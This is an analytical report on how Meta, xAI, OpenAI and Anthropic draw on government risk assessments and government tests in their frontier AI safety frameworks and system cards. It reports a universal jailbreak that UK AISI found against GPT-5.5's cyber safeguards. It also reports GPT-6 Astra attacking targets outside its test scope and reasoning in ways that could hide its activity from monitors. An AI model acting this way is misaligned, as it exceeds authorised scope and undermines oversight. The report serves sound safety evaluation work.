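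According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the first Muse Spark solved 65.4% of Cybench on a single attempt, and Meta rated its cyber risk "moderate or lower". Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives 92.9% for the later model, and Meta could no longer rule out a high rating before safeguards. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 0.5% on CyScenarioBench and 0.8% on ExploitGym, two much harder tests. These low averages don't rule out a high rating, because under the framework a single working attack on a critical flaw in popular software can be enough for one.

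### Small groups and known weapons

Meta's first chemical and biological outcome is the spread of known "medium-impact" weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one of this outcome's two scenarios, small cells of such people learn enough science to carry out complex chemical or biological work.

| Step | Meta's content | What a government assessment could add | Source Meta gives |
|---|---|---|---|
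| Outcome | Known medium-impact weapons spread to people with low or moderate skill | Which weapons count, and whether such people can already make them | Its own four criteria |
| Threat scenario | Small cells learn enough science for complex work | Who the cells are and where earlier ones failed | Experts and "engagements with governments", in general terms |
| Enabling capability | Graduate-level science, specialist knowledge and explanations for non-experts, among others | Whether knowledge, practical skill or materials hold the cells back | None |
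| Test | Automated tests, attempts by experts to misuse the model, and human studies | Tasks, volunteers and a comparison group | Comparison with experts, where possible |

The outcome resembles a judgement in the US Department of Homeland Security's 2024 report, which said that AI may make malign actors better at CBRN attacks. Meta doesn't cite the report, which would have been most useful for the first two steps.

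The example capabilities all concern knowledge. This matters because Bengio and colleagues found it hard to assess the extent to which material barriers still hinder attackers. Meta writes that it "may" consider access to restricted materials and laboratories, but doesn't explain how that would affect a rating.

Meta's July report covers this outcome and the spread of high-impact weapons to skilled groups. The table lists percentage scores for the tests closest to the small-cells scenario. It leaves out a test of biological design tools because Meta links those tools to highly skilled attackers.

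| Test | Subject | Source of the test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Virology laboratory problems | SecureBio and partners | 49.7 | 52.0 |
| MBCT | Molecular biology | SecureBio | 54.4 | 53.2 |
| HPCT | Human pathogens | SecureBio | 55.7 | 61.9 |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous knowledge in biology | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| WMDP-Chem | Hazardous knowledge in chemistry | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 85.6 | 87.0 |
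| ProtocolQA | Laboratory protocols | FutureHouse | 87.3 | 88.0 |
| SeqQA | DNA and protein sequences | FutureHouse | 97.3 | 98.2 |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | Planning DNA assembly | SecureBio | 96.8 | 97.0 |
| ABC-Bench, liquid handling | Programming a laboratory robot | SecureBio | 92.3 | 93.7 |
| ABC-Bench, screening evasion | Getting past checks on DNA orders | SecureBio | 54.1 | 63.2 |

No government body created any of these ten tests. SecureBio, the nonprofit that also works with OpenAI and Anthropic, created six of them. Meta also had help from consultants with decades of experience in biodefence and biosecurity, who may have drawn on official knowledge. Biodefence is largely government work, so some of them have probably seen official assessments, including classified ones.

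Meta rated the first Muse Spark high for chemical and biological capabilities because, given the test results, it couldn't rule out a material contribution to the scenarios. The rating doesn't follow from any particular score, since Meta's framework sets no pass mark for these capabilities, unlike the 75% for cyber. Meta kept the rating for Muse Spark 1.1, which scored higher on nine of the ten tests. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives similar figures for the Contemplating version, such as 51.9% on VCT and 60.9% on HPCT. Meta couldn't rule out a high rating for that version either, and reused Muse Spark's safeguards.

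These tests measure what the model can do by itself, but the scenario is about what a small cell could do with the model's help. The UK AI Security Institute's protocol-writing trial with non-scientists was closer to the scenario. The institute reported the result about four months before Meta published version 2 of the framework. Meta allows for human studies in the framework but doesn't mention this one.

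For the first Muse Spark, Meta also ran "bottleneck" tests on abilities that could help someone actually use a weapon. Meta compared the model with three unnamed open-source models:

| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Best open-source model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7% | 53.3% |
| Biological threats | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| Operational execution | 92.0% | 92.0% |

Judging by these scores, an attacker who already had the best open-source models would have gained little from Muse Spark except in chemistry. Meta still rated Muse Spark high, which is consistent with the net-new criterion, where the baseline is what people could do without general-purpose AI. Meta uses a different baseline for its uplift studies, where the comparison group may have existing AI models. An official assessment of what attackers already use would help Meta choose between the two baselines, and the choice could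 change the result.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 after deciding that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". The framework's example standard for this step is at least 80% refusals or safe responses on SecureBio's BioTIER test, and at least 40% when the requests include techniques for getting around the safeguards. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 97.7% on BioTIER. Meta gives no source for either minimum and does not link either to the number of attacks the safeguards would prevent.

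According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*, Meta's behavioral tests of Muse Spark also included PropensityBench, which researchers at the university and Scale AI developed. It has 5,874 scenarios in which a model under pressure can choose a dangerous tool, such as one that overrides an industrial safety warning.

### Government references gained and lost

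Meta's first framework, from February 2025, was more directly connected to governments. Meta (2025) wrote at the start of the introduction that the document was in line with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the company had signed in May 2024 at the time of the Seoul AI summit. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes companies as trying to appear to meet those commitments before a deadline at the Paris summit.

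Meta removed its reference to the Seoul commitments in version 2, and Anthropic has also dropped its mention of them. The commitments were promises about process, so Meta could delete the reference without changing an outcome or a test, but they helped explain why the first framework existed.

| Government reference | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Start of the introduction | Gone |
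| Sanctions screening | Example of a safeguard | Gone |
| "Engagements with governments" inform threat modelling | Yes | Yes |
| Governments among the groups whose work Meta follows | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries of internal-use risks for "relevant authorities" | No | Yes, "as appropriate" |
| New regulatory requirements as a reason to publish a report | No | Yes |

Sanctions screening would have relied quite directly on government judgements, because governments decide whom to sanction. Meta may still carry out this screening, but no longer lists it among the framework's safeguards.

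Meta probably made the additions partly because California requires such summaries, although it doesn't name the state. Version 2 also covers any new model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a figure that California uses to define a frontier model. If Meta took the figure from the law, the law helps determine which models Meta must assess, even though Meta doesn't cite it.

The last quarter of version 2 covers the later loss-of-control tests, emerging risks, future work and the appendices. In it, Meta mentions governments only once, listing them with academics, policymakers and civil society groups as part of the AI community through which it follows technical developments. That sentence and the one about "engagements with governments" were both in the first version, and neither indicates whether officials prompted any of the changes between the two versions.

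Some of those changes were large. The entry for high-risk models went from "Do not release" in the first version to "Deploy with mitigations" in version 2. Meta presented the new framework alongside its Muse Spark report in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Muse Spark rated high-risk without safeguards, so the needs of that release may explain the new wording better than a government finding would. However, Meta had also told staff in the first version to reduce a high risk to moderate, so the change may be smaller in practice than in wording.

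Meta also widened its first cyber outcome. The 2025 scenario involved a fully patched company network with the best available protection, whereas the new one involves a target with security typical of its kind. The new scenario is closer to NCSC's 2025 judgement about unpatched systems and easier for a model to carry out. Meta promises to justify changes in a log at the end of the framework, but it left this change out of the log and gave no reasons for the others.

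Loss of control was the main new risk domain. Meta says it identified the domain's two outcomes, losing the ability to test a model before release and losing the ability to monitor it afterwards, through internal research and threat modelling. It discusses models replicating themselves and independently acquiring money or computing power only as emerging threats, which it expects to need new kinds of tests. The UK AI Security Institute had already tested models on both with RepliBench.

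## xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and other developers

In 2025, xAI used government lists of dangerous pathogens and chemicals to define what its Grok models should refuse to help with. By June 2026 it had dropped those lists from its framework and was taking its risk domains from a European Union code. Neither its December 2025 framework nor its June 2026 one names a government assessment of AI risk.

xAI, founded by Elon Musk, is now part of SpaceX and does business as SpaceXAI. It published its Grok 4.6 model card on 12 August 2026 and revised it five days later. Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September. Grok 4.7 has its own model card, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*.

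### Official lists in the 2025 frameworks

xAI (2025) published a *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August 2025. In December, xAI (2025) renamed it the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* and kept most of the text. Both versions use a threat model in which someone plans a biological attack, finds a design for the agent, builds it, tests it and tries again with what they have learned. xAI credits this model to a 2023 paper by Nelson and Rose. It then picked the steps where Grok should not give substantial help, such as getting around controls on laboratory supplies, and set up filters to block conversations about them.

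One of those steps was acquiring or producing dangerous materials, which xAI defined with three official lists. The US Select Agents list covers pathogens and toxins that the American government regulates as severe threats. The Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate their export controls, keeps another list of pathogens. Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals with few uses except as weapons.

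These were shaping citations. If US officials had added a newly discovered virus to the Select Agents list, xAI's restriction would have covered it without any change to the framework. OpenAI's highest biological threshold mentions "regulated" threats but doesn't specify whose regulations count. xAI also restricted procedures for work at biosafety levels 3 and 4 in unapproved facilities. It therefore relied on the government's judgements about particular microbes, whereas Anthropic had borrowed only the format of the biosafety levels.

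Like the CDC's categories, however, the lists don't assess AI, so xAI had to decide for itself where a chatbot would make a difference.

Government staff may have helped with that decision. xAI writes that it identified the steps "in close collaboration" with experts at SecureBio, RAND, EBRC (an engineering biology consortium) and NIST, a government agency. xAI acknowledges official help with safeguards more specifically than Google DeepMind or Meta does in its framework, but it doesn't describe what NIST contributed or cite any NIST document.

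xAI treated the government's work as a reason to worry less about nuclear weapons. It was "reasonably confident" that its models had not been trained on sensitive nuclear information, because of the international nonproliferation regime and programmes run by the US Department of Energy. It also argued that strict controls on nuclear material would stop anyone from acting on information from Grok. Both arguments are plausible, but they depend on how well the controls work, and xAI cites no official assessment of their effectiveness.

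### A legal definition that changed the focus but not the tests

In August 2025, xAI said it focused particularly on requests that might lead to more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. In December, it adopted the definition of catastrophic risk in California's new law, which covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

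The law therefore changed the framework's stated focus. The benchmarks and the pass marks for releasing a model stayed the same, so the new definition had no visible effect on testing. The June 2026 version gives no figure for deaths or damage.

### The European code in the June 2026 framework

xAI (2026) lists four risk domains in the current framework: CBRN, offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It attributes them to "early analysis", and a footnote explains that this followed the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act.

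The footnote is the only stated basis for xAI's choice of domains. Google DeepMind similarly credits "early research" for its four domains but gives no source. The two companies' passages on identifying risks have other similarities, including the phrase "relevant external research". Google DeepMind published its version two months earlier, so xAI may have borrowed some of the wording.

The code also seems to have influenced xAI's procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares companies' frameworks with the code, signatories must compile a list of risks, analyse their characteristics and consider "model-independent" data. xAI promises to do all three, and its sources of model-independent data include literature reviews, incident databases and expert interviews. A literature review could easily include the *International AI Safety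 Report* or the NCSC's cyber assessments, but xAI names neither.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, reports results from MakeMeSay, a manipulation test in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword. Grok 4.20 won 8% of the games, down from 13% for Grok 4. The June framework then named harmful manipulation as one of its main risk domains, but SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports no manipulation test. The company may have run one without publishing it.

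The June framework also refers to two NIST documents. xAI writes that it evaluates one of them, the AI Risk Management Framework, every year and integrates it into its benchmarks and safeguards. In December it gave an example, "aligning WMDP with biosecurity consensus", which it has since removed. It is hard to see what xAI would have aligned, because other organisations wrote the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge and the NIST framework doesn't specify which biology questions to ask. xAI probably included the statement about the NIST framework because of California's disclosure requirement for such standards.

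xAI says it based its security standards on the other NIST document, 800-171, which lists requirements for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' systems. In 2025 xAI claimed only that its security could stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. Its current framework requires a written security goal that also covers state-sponsored attackers.

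| Official material | xAI framework | Risk domain | Job | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select Agents, Australia Group and Schedule 1 lists | August and December 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons | Define a safeguard | Shaping |
| Biosafety levels 3 and 4 | August and December 2025 | Biological weapons | Define a safeguard | Shaping |
| California's definition of catastrophic risk | December 2025 | All | Set the focus; legal compliance | Shaping, but no test changed |
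| EU Code of Practice | June 2026 | All | Choose risk domains | Shaping |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | December 2025 and June 2026 | All | Context, probably legal compliance | Decorative |
| NIST 800-171 | June 2026 | Theft of models | Define a safeguard | Shaping |

The official material in the current framework is all process guidance, except for the code's list of domains. None of it estimates how likely an attack is or how much AI would help an attacker. The 2025 frameworks had five shaping citations, counting the three lists separately. xAI removed all five from the June version without giving a reason.

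### Where the pass marks came from

xAI wrote in 2025 that it used public benchmarks to measure safety "transparently". A public benchmark lets outsiders repeat a test and compare models from different companies, though its questions may end up in training data, as OpenAI suspected with ExploitBench.

The 2025 frameworks named several public benchmarks for biology and hacking but set no pass mark for any of them. They set only two pass marks for release. The first was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally. The second was an answer rate below 5% on a private set of restricted biology and chemistry questions that xAI had written with SecureBio.

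The private set may draw indirectly on government material. xAI probably used the steps it had worked out with NIST and others to decide which questions to restrict, and one of those steps relied on the official lists. If so, a change to the Select Agents list could have changed the test. The 1 in 20 figure has no government source.

It also weights every question equally. With 200 restricted questions, a model could answer nine and still pass, even if all nine concerned the hardest step in making a weapon. A government assessment of where past attackers failed would have helped xAI decide which questions should count for more.

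xAI's 50% limit for dishonesty on MASK was lenient. Grok 4, which was already available when xAI published the August framework, had a dishonesty rate of 43%, and Grok 4.20 later scored 27%. xAI gives no reason for choosing 50%, and no government assessment specifies how often a model may lie. The company has since changed the grading so that obvious role-playing no longer counts as lying. Grok 4.6 scored 1.9% under the new rules, but that score isn't comparable with the earlier ones.

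The April card, published while the December framework was in force, gives no score on the SecureBio questions. It reports that the filter refuses "almost all" direct requests for restricted knowledge. Readers therefore can't check whether Grok 4.20 met the only pass mark that concerned weapons.

### Thresholds without numbers

SpaceXAI writes in the Grok 4.6 card that the June framework "defines the capability thresholds" for its biology and chemistry tests. It also reports that the model scored below those thresholds on dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses). The framework mentions thresholds and risk tiers but gives no values for them and names no benchmarks.

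The missing values matter more because of the scores. The table compares two Grok models with the April card's human baselines, which come from earlier research.

| Test | Human baseline | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, virology | 22% | 54% | 67.4% |
| WMDP, biology | 61% | 91% | 90.0% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 43% | 90% | 85.3% |

Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on VCT, about three times the human baseline. If xAI has a threshold for that test, it must be higher than this score. OpenAI bases the pass marks for its High biological threshold on experts' scores, and a similar rule would have put Grok 4.6 well over the threshold. xAI may have good reasons for a higher one, since these tests don't measure whether someone could make a weapon in practice. In April it also warned that the human baselines probably understate what specialists can do in their own field. But people outside the company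 can't assess a threshold without knowing what it is.

Grok 4.20 solved 53% of the hacking challenges in Cybench. xAI concluded that the model didn't substantially increase cybersecurity risk because its score did not exceed "the current frontier of capabilities". By that logic, which resembles Google DeepMind's reasoning about releases, a very dangerous model could pass as long as a competitor's model was at least as capable.

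xAI's account of the cyber threat changed sharply between December and June. In December it cited unnamed third-party assessments that its models were less capable than a human professional, and it relied on ordinary refusals. In June it called frontier models capable of "meaningful uplift" in developing exploits and planning attacks, with lower barriers for unskilled attackers and faster operations for well-resourced ones. This resembles the NCSC's judgement from May 2025, but that assessment was already available when xAI wrote the December version. Better models probably explain the change more fully than any government document does.

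In April, xAI explained its emphasis on biological weapons by citing a 2025 research paper by Brent and McKelvey. The Grok 4.6 card has 37 references, including four system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI, but no government document.

### Refusing too much and refusing too little

The strongest outside evidence on Grok 4.6's biological safeguards comes from LatchBio, a company that tested whether models could recognise dangerous work disguised as ordinary research, for example by hiding the hazard in a mislabelled data file. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the 46 dangerous tasks, completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and was the only model to score above 50% on both.

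Grok 4.6 refused 100% of the questions in xAI's own dangerous biology and chemistry sets, but it failed to refuse about 41% of LatchBio's disguised tasks. It would have far exceeded a limit of 1 in 20 on the LatchBio test. Whether a model passes therefore depends heavily on the questions. An official account of how attackers conceal their purpose would help a developer decide which test is more realistic.

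LatchBio combines the two rates into a harmonic mean, which gives refusals and routine work equal importance. If a model refuses a share *r* of the dangerous tasks and completes a share *c* of the routine ones, then:

score = 2*rc* / (*r* + *c*)

Grok 4.6's rates give it a score of about 62%. A more cautious model that refused 90% of dangerous tasks but completed only 40% of routine ones would score about 55% and rank lower.

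xAI agrees with this weighting. It considers the risk of refusing legitimate biology "equally serious" to the risk of helping an attacker, because unnecessary refusals could slow down the people who detect outbreaks. That is a real cost, and a doctor is far more likely than a terrorist to ask about a virus. But one success by an attacker could do much more damage than many refusals, so the comparison depends on how likely and how severe an attack would be. Government risk assessments are meant to inform exactly this judgement, and xAI cites none.

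When Grok 4.7 came out, SpaceX said the model had set records on LatchBio's benchmark and on HackerBench, according to Deutscher. HackerBench is SpaceX's own test.

### Selling to governments

Selling to governments may have led xAI to cite more official security standards, but its documents don't show the same effect for risk assessments. xAI added NIST 800-171, which contractors use to protect government information, to its framework two months before Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made Grok 4.6 available in GovCloud on 28 August 2026 (AWS, 2026). GovCloud is the part of AWS built for US government agencies and their contractors. The timing suggests that government customers influenced xAI's choice of standard, although xAI doesn't give them as the reason.

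A government buyer can require a supplier to protect data in a certain way and check that it does. An assessment of who might build a biological weapon creates no comparable requirement, so a sales team has little reason to ask for it. In its June framework, xAI mentions government agencies as trusted customers who may get fuller access to its models, but no longer as partners in identifying the steps to block.

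Microsoft also sells widely to governments. The February 2026 version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed to identify highly capable models before the relevant risks emerge, while a broader company programme covers the rest. Microsoft describes the framework as a set of processes to which it can apply the best available tests and risk management techniques, and expects to revise it significantly. It would therefore be easy for Microsoft to add a new official assessment, but the company could also follow the processes without one.

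### Other companies and Chinese developers

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR's 2025 list of twelve developers with frameworks includes ten of them, plus NVIDIA and Magic, which were not among the sixteen. The table leaves out the companies already discussed at length.

| Developer | Framework | Version or date of listing | Made the promise in May 2024 |
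|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 | Yes |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Listed in 2025 | Yes |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Listed in 2025 | Yes |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Listed in 2025 | Yes |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Listed in 2025 | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Listed in 2025 | No |
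| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Listed in 2025 | No |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | None listed | November 2025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | None listed | November 2025 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | None listed | November 2025 | No |

The promise probably explains why several of these frameworks exist, but neither it nor their titles show which threats a company took seriously or why. NVIDIA's "risk assessment", for instance, is a company document, not a government one. xAI's practice is a poor guide to whether Amazon, Cohere or the others cite official assessments, because their customers and legal duties differ.

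The three Chinese entries come from the Future of Life Institute's comparison, which listed a framework for each of five American developers but none for Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai is the most notable of the three because it had promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and the deadline had passed nine months earlier. Without frameworks, these companies had no equivalent place to cite the *International AI Safety Report* or China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. They could still have used both documents internally, and any of them may have published a framework since November 2025.

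## Government tests and classified advice in model documentation

Government evidence is easier to find in system cards than in safety frameworks, because government bodies test some models and developers report the results. In the system card for GPT-5.5, a model released in April 2026, OpenAI reports four sets of government tests, two by CAISI and two by UK AISI. None of the card's 13 references is to a government document.

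### Government tests of GPT-5.5

For the capability tests, both agencies received two checkpoints (saved versions of a model). One was representative of the version OpenAI planned to launch, and the other refused fewer requests. Testers need the second kind because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could answer a dangerous question.

CAISI, working with other US government partners, examined whether GPT-5.5 could give technical help to biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. It found no "broad increase" in such abilities over a version of GPT-5 that rarely refuses. OpenAI gives this result in a single sentence, without a score or the number of scenarios. The word "broad" leaves open the possibility of an increase in some narrower area. The comparison also measures only the change from GPT-5, so if GPT-5 could already help an expert a great deal, GPT-5.5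 could help just as much and still get this result.

CAISI's finding focuses on experts, so it is more relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology than to its High threshold, which concerns novices. OpenAI doesn't connect the finding to either threshold.

In cybersecurity, CAISI found that GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on capture-the-flag challenges and a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, though OpenAI again gives no scores. CAISI's experts also tested the model by hand and saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex.

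It is much more exact about UK AISI's cyber tests. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% (±12.9 points) of the institute's expert-level tasks in at least one of five attempts, compared with 71.4% (±19.8 points) for GPT-5.4. The ranges overlap, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, but a reader can work it out from the margins. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, a common formula for the 95% margin is:

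margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1))

UK AISI probably used 21 expert tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. Those counts give 90.5% ± 12.9 and 71.4% ± 19.8, which match the published figures exactly.

GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, when the best result by any model was three in ten. The simulation was like the one later used to test Kimi K3. UK AISI thought GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. The model failed a second simulation that involved an industrial control system. Its performance was still improving when it reached the institute's limits on how much text it could process, so these results probably underestimate its abilities.

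OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cybersecurity but below Critical. OpenAI ruled out Critical based on its own tests against well-protected software, in which the model produced no working exploit of critical severity. UK AISI's results are consistent with that rating, but OpenAI doesn't give them as a reason for it.

### A safeguard that changed

The remaining test had the clearest effect. UK AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. In six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. But the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked, and OpenAI released the model without that verification.

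OpenAI also hired outside red teams to try to make the system fail, and the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that those teams had found and OpenAI had confirmed. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the known weaknesses, but weaker evidence about undiscovered ones, since UK AISI had needed only six hours to find one.

Shakeel Hashim argues in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Hashim accepts that the new safeguards may be robust and that monitoring and account bans add protection, but objects that a company can release a model whether or not a government body has been able to check its work.

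OpenAI had described a more complete process the year before. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) summarises an update from that September describing how the company and the two agencies tested safeguards, strengthened them and retested them. This led to changes in monitoring, product settings and policy enforcement. For GPT-5.5, the agency found a problem and the company responded, but the final retest failed for a technical reason.

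### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In OpenAI's next cards, UK AISI also tests how the models themselves behave. The July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 has one section on the institute's tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and another on monitorability (whether people can tell when it doesn't). The two sections start on consecutive pages, while the chapter on biological and chemical capabilities is about eleven pages long. OpenAI did not link the US government's request for a limited first release of GPT-5.6 to any test.

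In September, UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. Other language models simulated every tool, so Astra could not reach a real system. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). In a separate test, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

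It is hard to know how Astra would behave outside a simulation. Astra often considered in its written reasoning that the environment might be fake, and it was sometimes right. It may have attacked only because it thought nobody would get hurt. But other companies' models have acted outside their instructions after wrongly deciding that parts of their environment were simulated. UK AISI has disclosed that, in one incident during its own cyber testing, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations.

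UK AISI could read Astra's raw reasoning, which ordinary users can't. It found that, without writing any reasoning down, Astra could solve about half of the competition maths problems at a difficulty of 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. When told to write its reasoning in a particular way, Astra complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Both abilities could help a model hide what it is doing. UK AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitoring, and it could not complete the tests in which Astra would have worked as an agent.

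OpenAI refers to the maths result when it discusses a similar finding of its own, so the government test serves as evidence. The test doesn't appear to have changed any safeguards. OpenAI attributes its new monitoring system for outside users to its experience running Astra internally.

| Model | Tester and subject | Published result | Effect that OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | CAISI, biology | No "broad increase" over GPT-5 | None |
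| GPT-5.5 | CAISI, cyber | Better on benchmarks, marginally better in expert probing | None |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI, cyber | 90.5% of expert tasks; one of ten network attacks | None |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI, cyber safeguards | Universal jailbreak after six hours | Safeguards changed, final version unverified |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI, monitorability | 3.6 minutes and 48%, as given in Astra's card | None linked to a test |
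| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI, alignment | Out-of-scope attacks in 12% or 0.4% of runs | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI, monitorability | 31 minutes and 93% | None |

In the sections on Astra's biological and cyber capabilities, OpenAI names SecureBio and Irregular as the outside testers and doesn't mention CAISI, which had tested GPT-5.5 in both areas. CAISI may still have tested Astra without OpenAI reporting it. In the section on jailbreaks, OpenAI reports work by SecureBio and four private organisations, but doesn't state whether UK AISI ever managed to verify the cyber safeguards.

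### Whose words they are

OpenAI presents all these findings in its own card, mostly by paraphrasing the agencies. For GPT-5.5, it covers CAISI's biology test in four sentences and the cyber test in five, and about half of these sentences describe how the tests were arranged. It covers UK AISI's cyber tests in several paragraphs, which include the agency's reservations about how realistic the tests were.

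Astra's card may keep more of UK AISI's own wording, since it has a list of "key findings" and separate notes on limitations. One sentence in that list begins "We note", and it is unclear whether "we" means the institute or OpenAI. The sentence is a warning against dismissing the results just because Astra recognised the simulation, and that warning carries more weight, or at least a different kind of weight, from an independent tester than from the company.

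The dangerous subject does not fully explain why CAISI's passages are so short. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested GPT-5.5's biological abilities in the same month, and the card gives SecureBio's findings on biological weapons more space than the US government's. OpenAI gives the dates of SecureBio's work, names two of the tests and reports SecureBio's doubts about whether the safeguards would resist a determined user.

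### How officials helped to build a nuclear classifier

Developers depend on government officials most when assessing nuclear weapons risks, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. A developer can hire a virologist to judge whether an answer about viruses is dangerous, but people who could judge an answer about warheads often can't explain their judgement to anyone without a security clearance. The developer may therefore be unable to score the answers in its own tests.

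Anthropic approached the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet later. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

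The tests led to a safeguard. On 21 August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, much as a spam filter does. This one separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic and NNSA built it in five steps:

1. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude models in a secure environment.
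2. Drawing on what they had learned, NNSA wrote a list of warning signs and kept its classification low enough to share with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that works in real time.
4. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless.
5. Anthropic ran the classifier on these prompts, NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made improvements and repeated the process.

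NNSA couldn't reveal secrets and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations, so artificial prompts suited both. The test set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

### What 96% accuracy means

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic doesn't give the mix of prompts, but it follows from these figures. With no false alarms, every error is a missed harmful prompt, so if *s* is the harmful share of the test set:

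1 − 0.962 = *s* × (1 − 0.948)

This gives *s* ≈ 0.73, so nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. In a set of 300, about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of almost 4%, at the 95% confidence level.

Even a much lower rate of false flags would matter, because nearly all real conversations are harmless. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous and that the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Out of ten million conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

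Anthropic had a mild version of this problem when it tried the classifier on some of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East prompted people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations and reviews them together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some deliberately alarming questions from Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running. Anthropic considers this a success but gives no accuracy figure for real use.

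NNSA supplied the warning signs and the example prompts, and it also checked the answers. That was probably unavoidable, since few others have the knowledge, but anything missing from its list of warning signs could also be missing from the test. Anthropic doesn't mention holding back a fresh set of prompts for the final measurement. If it reused prompts from earlier rounds, the 96% figure is probably too high.

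### OpenAI and Meta on nuclear weapons

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". It adds that anyone building a weapon would need fissile material (uranium or plutonium), special equipment and a way to deliver the weapon. OpenAI therefore builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. The framework's tiers for CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks specify only biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI plans to keep working on nuclear threat models and to consult "national security stakeholders", whom it does not name.

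Meta doesn't test for nuclear risk. The July 2026 report on Muse Spark 1.1 covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, categories Meta takes from its framework.

OpenAI's argument about physical barriers is strong for small groups, which are very unlikely to get enough fissile material. It is weaker for a government that already has the material, or could make it, but lacks some of the expertise. Such a programme might lack only information, and the officials who study these programmes are most likely to know whether it does.

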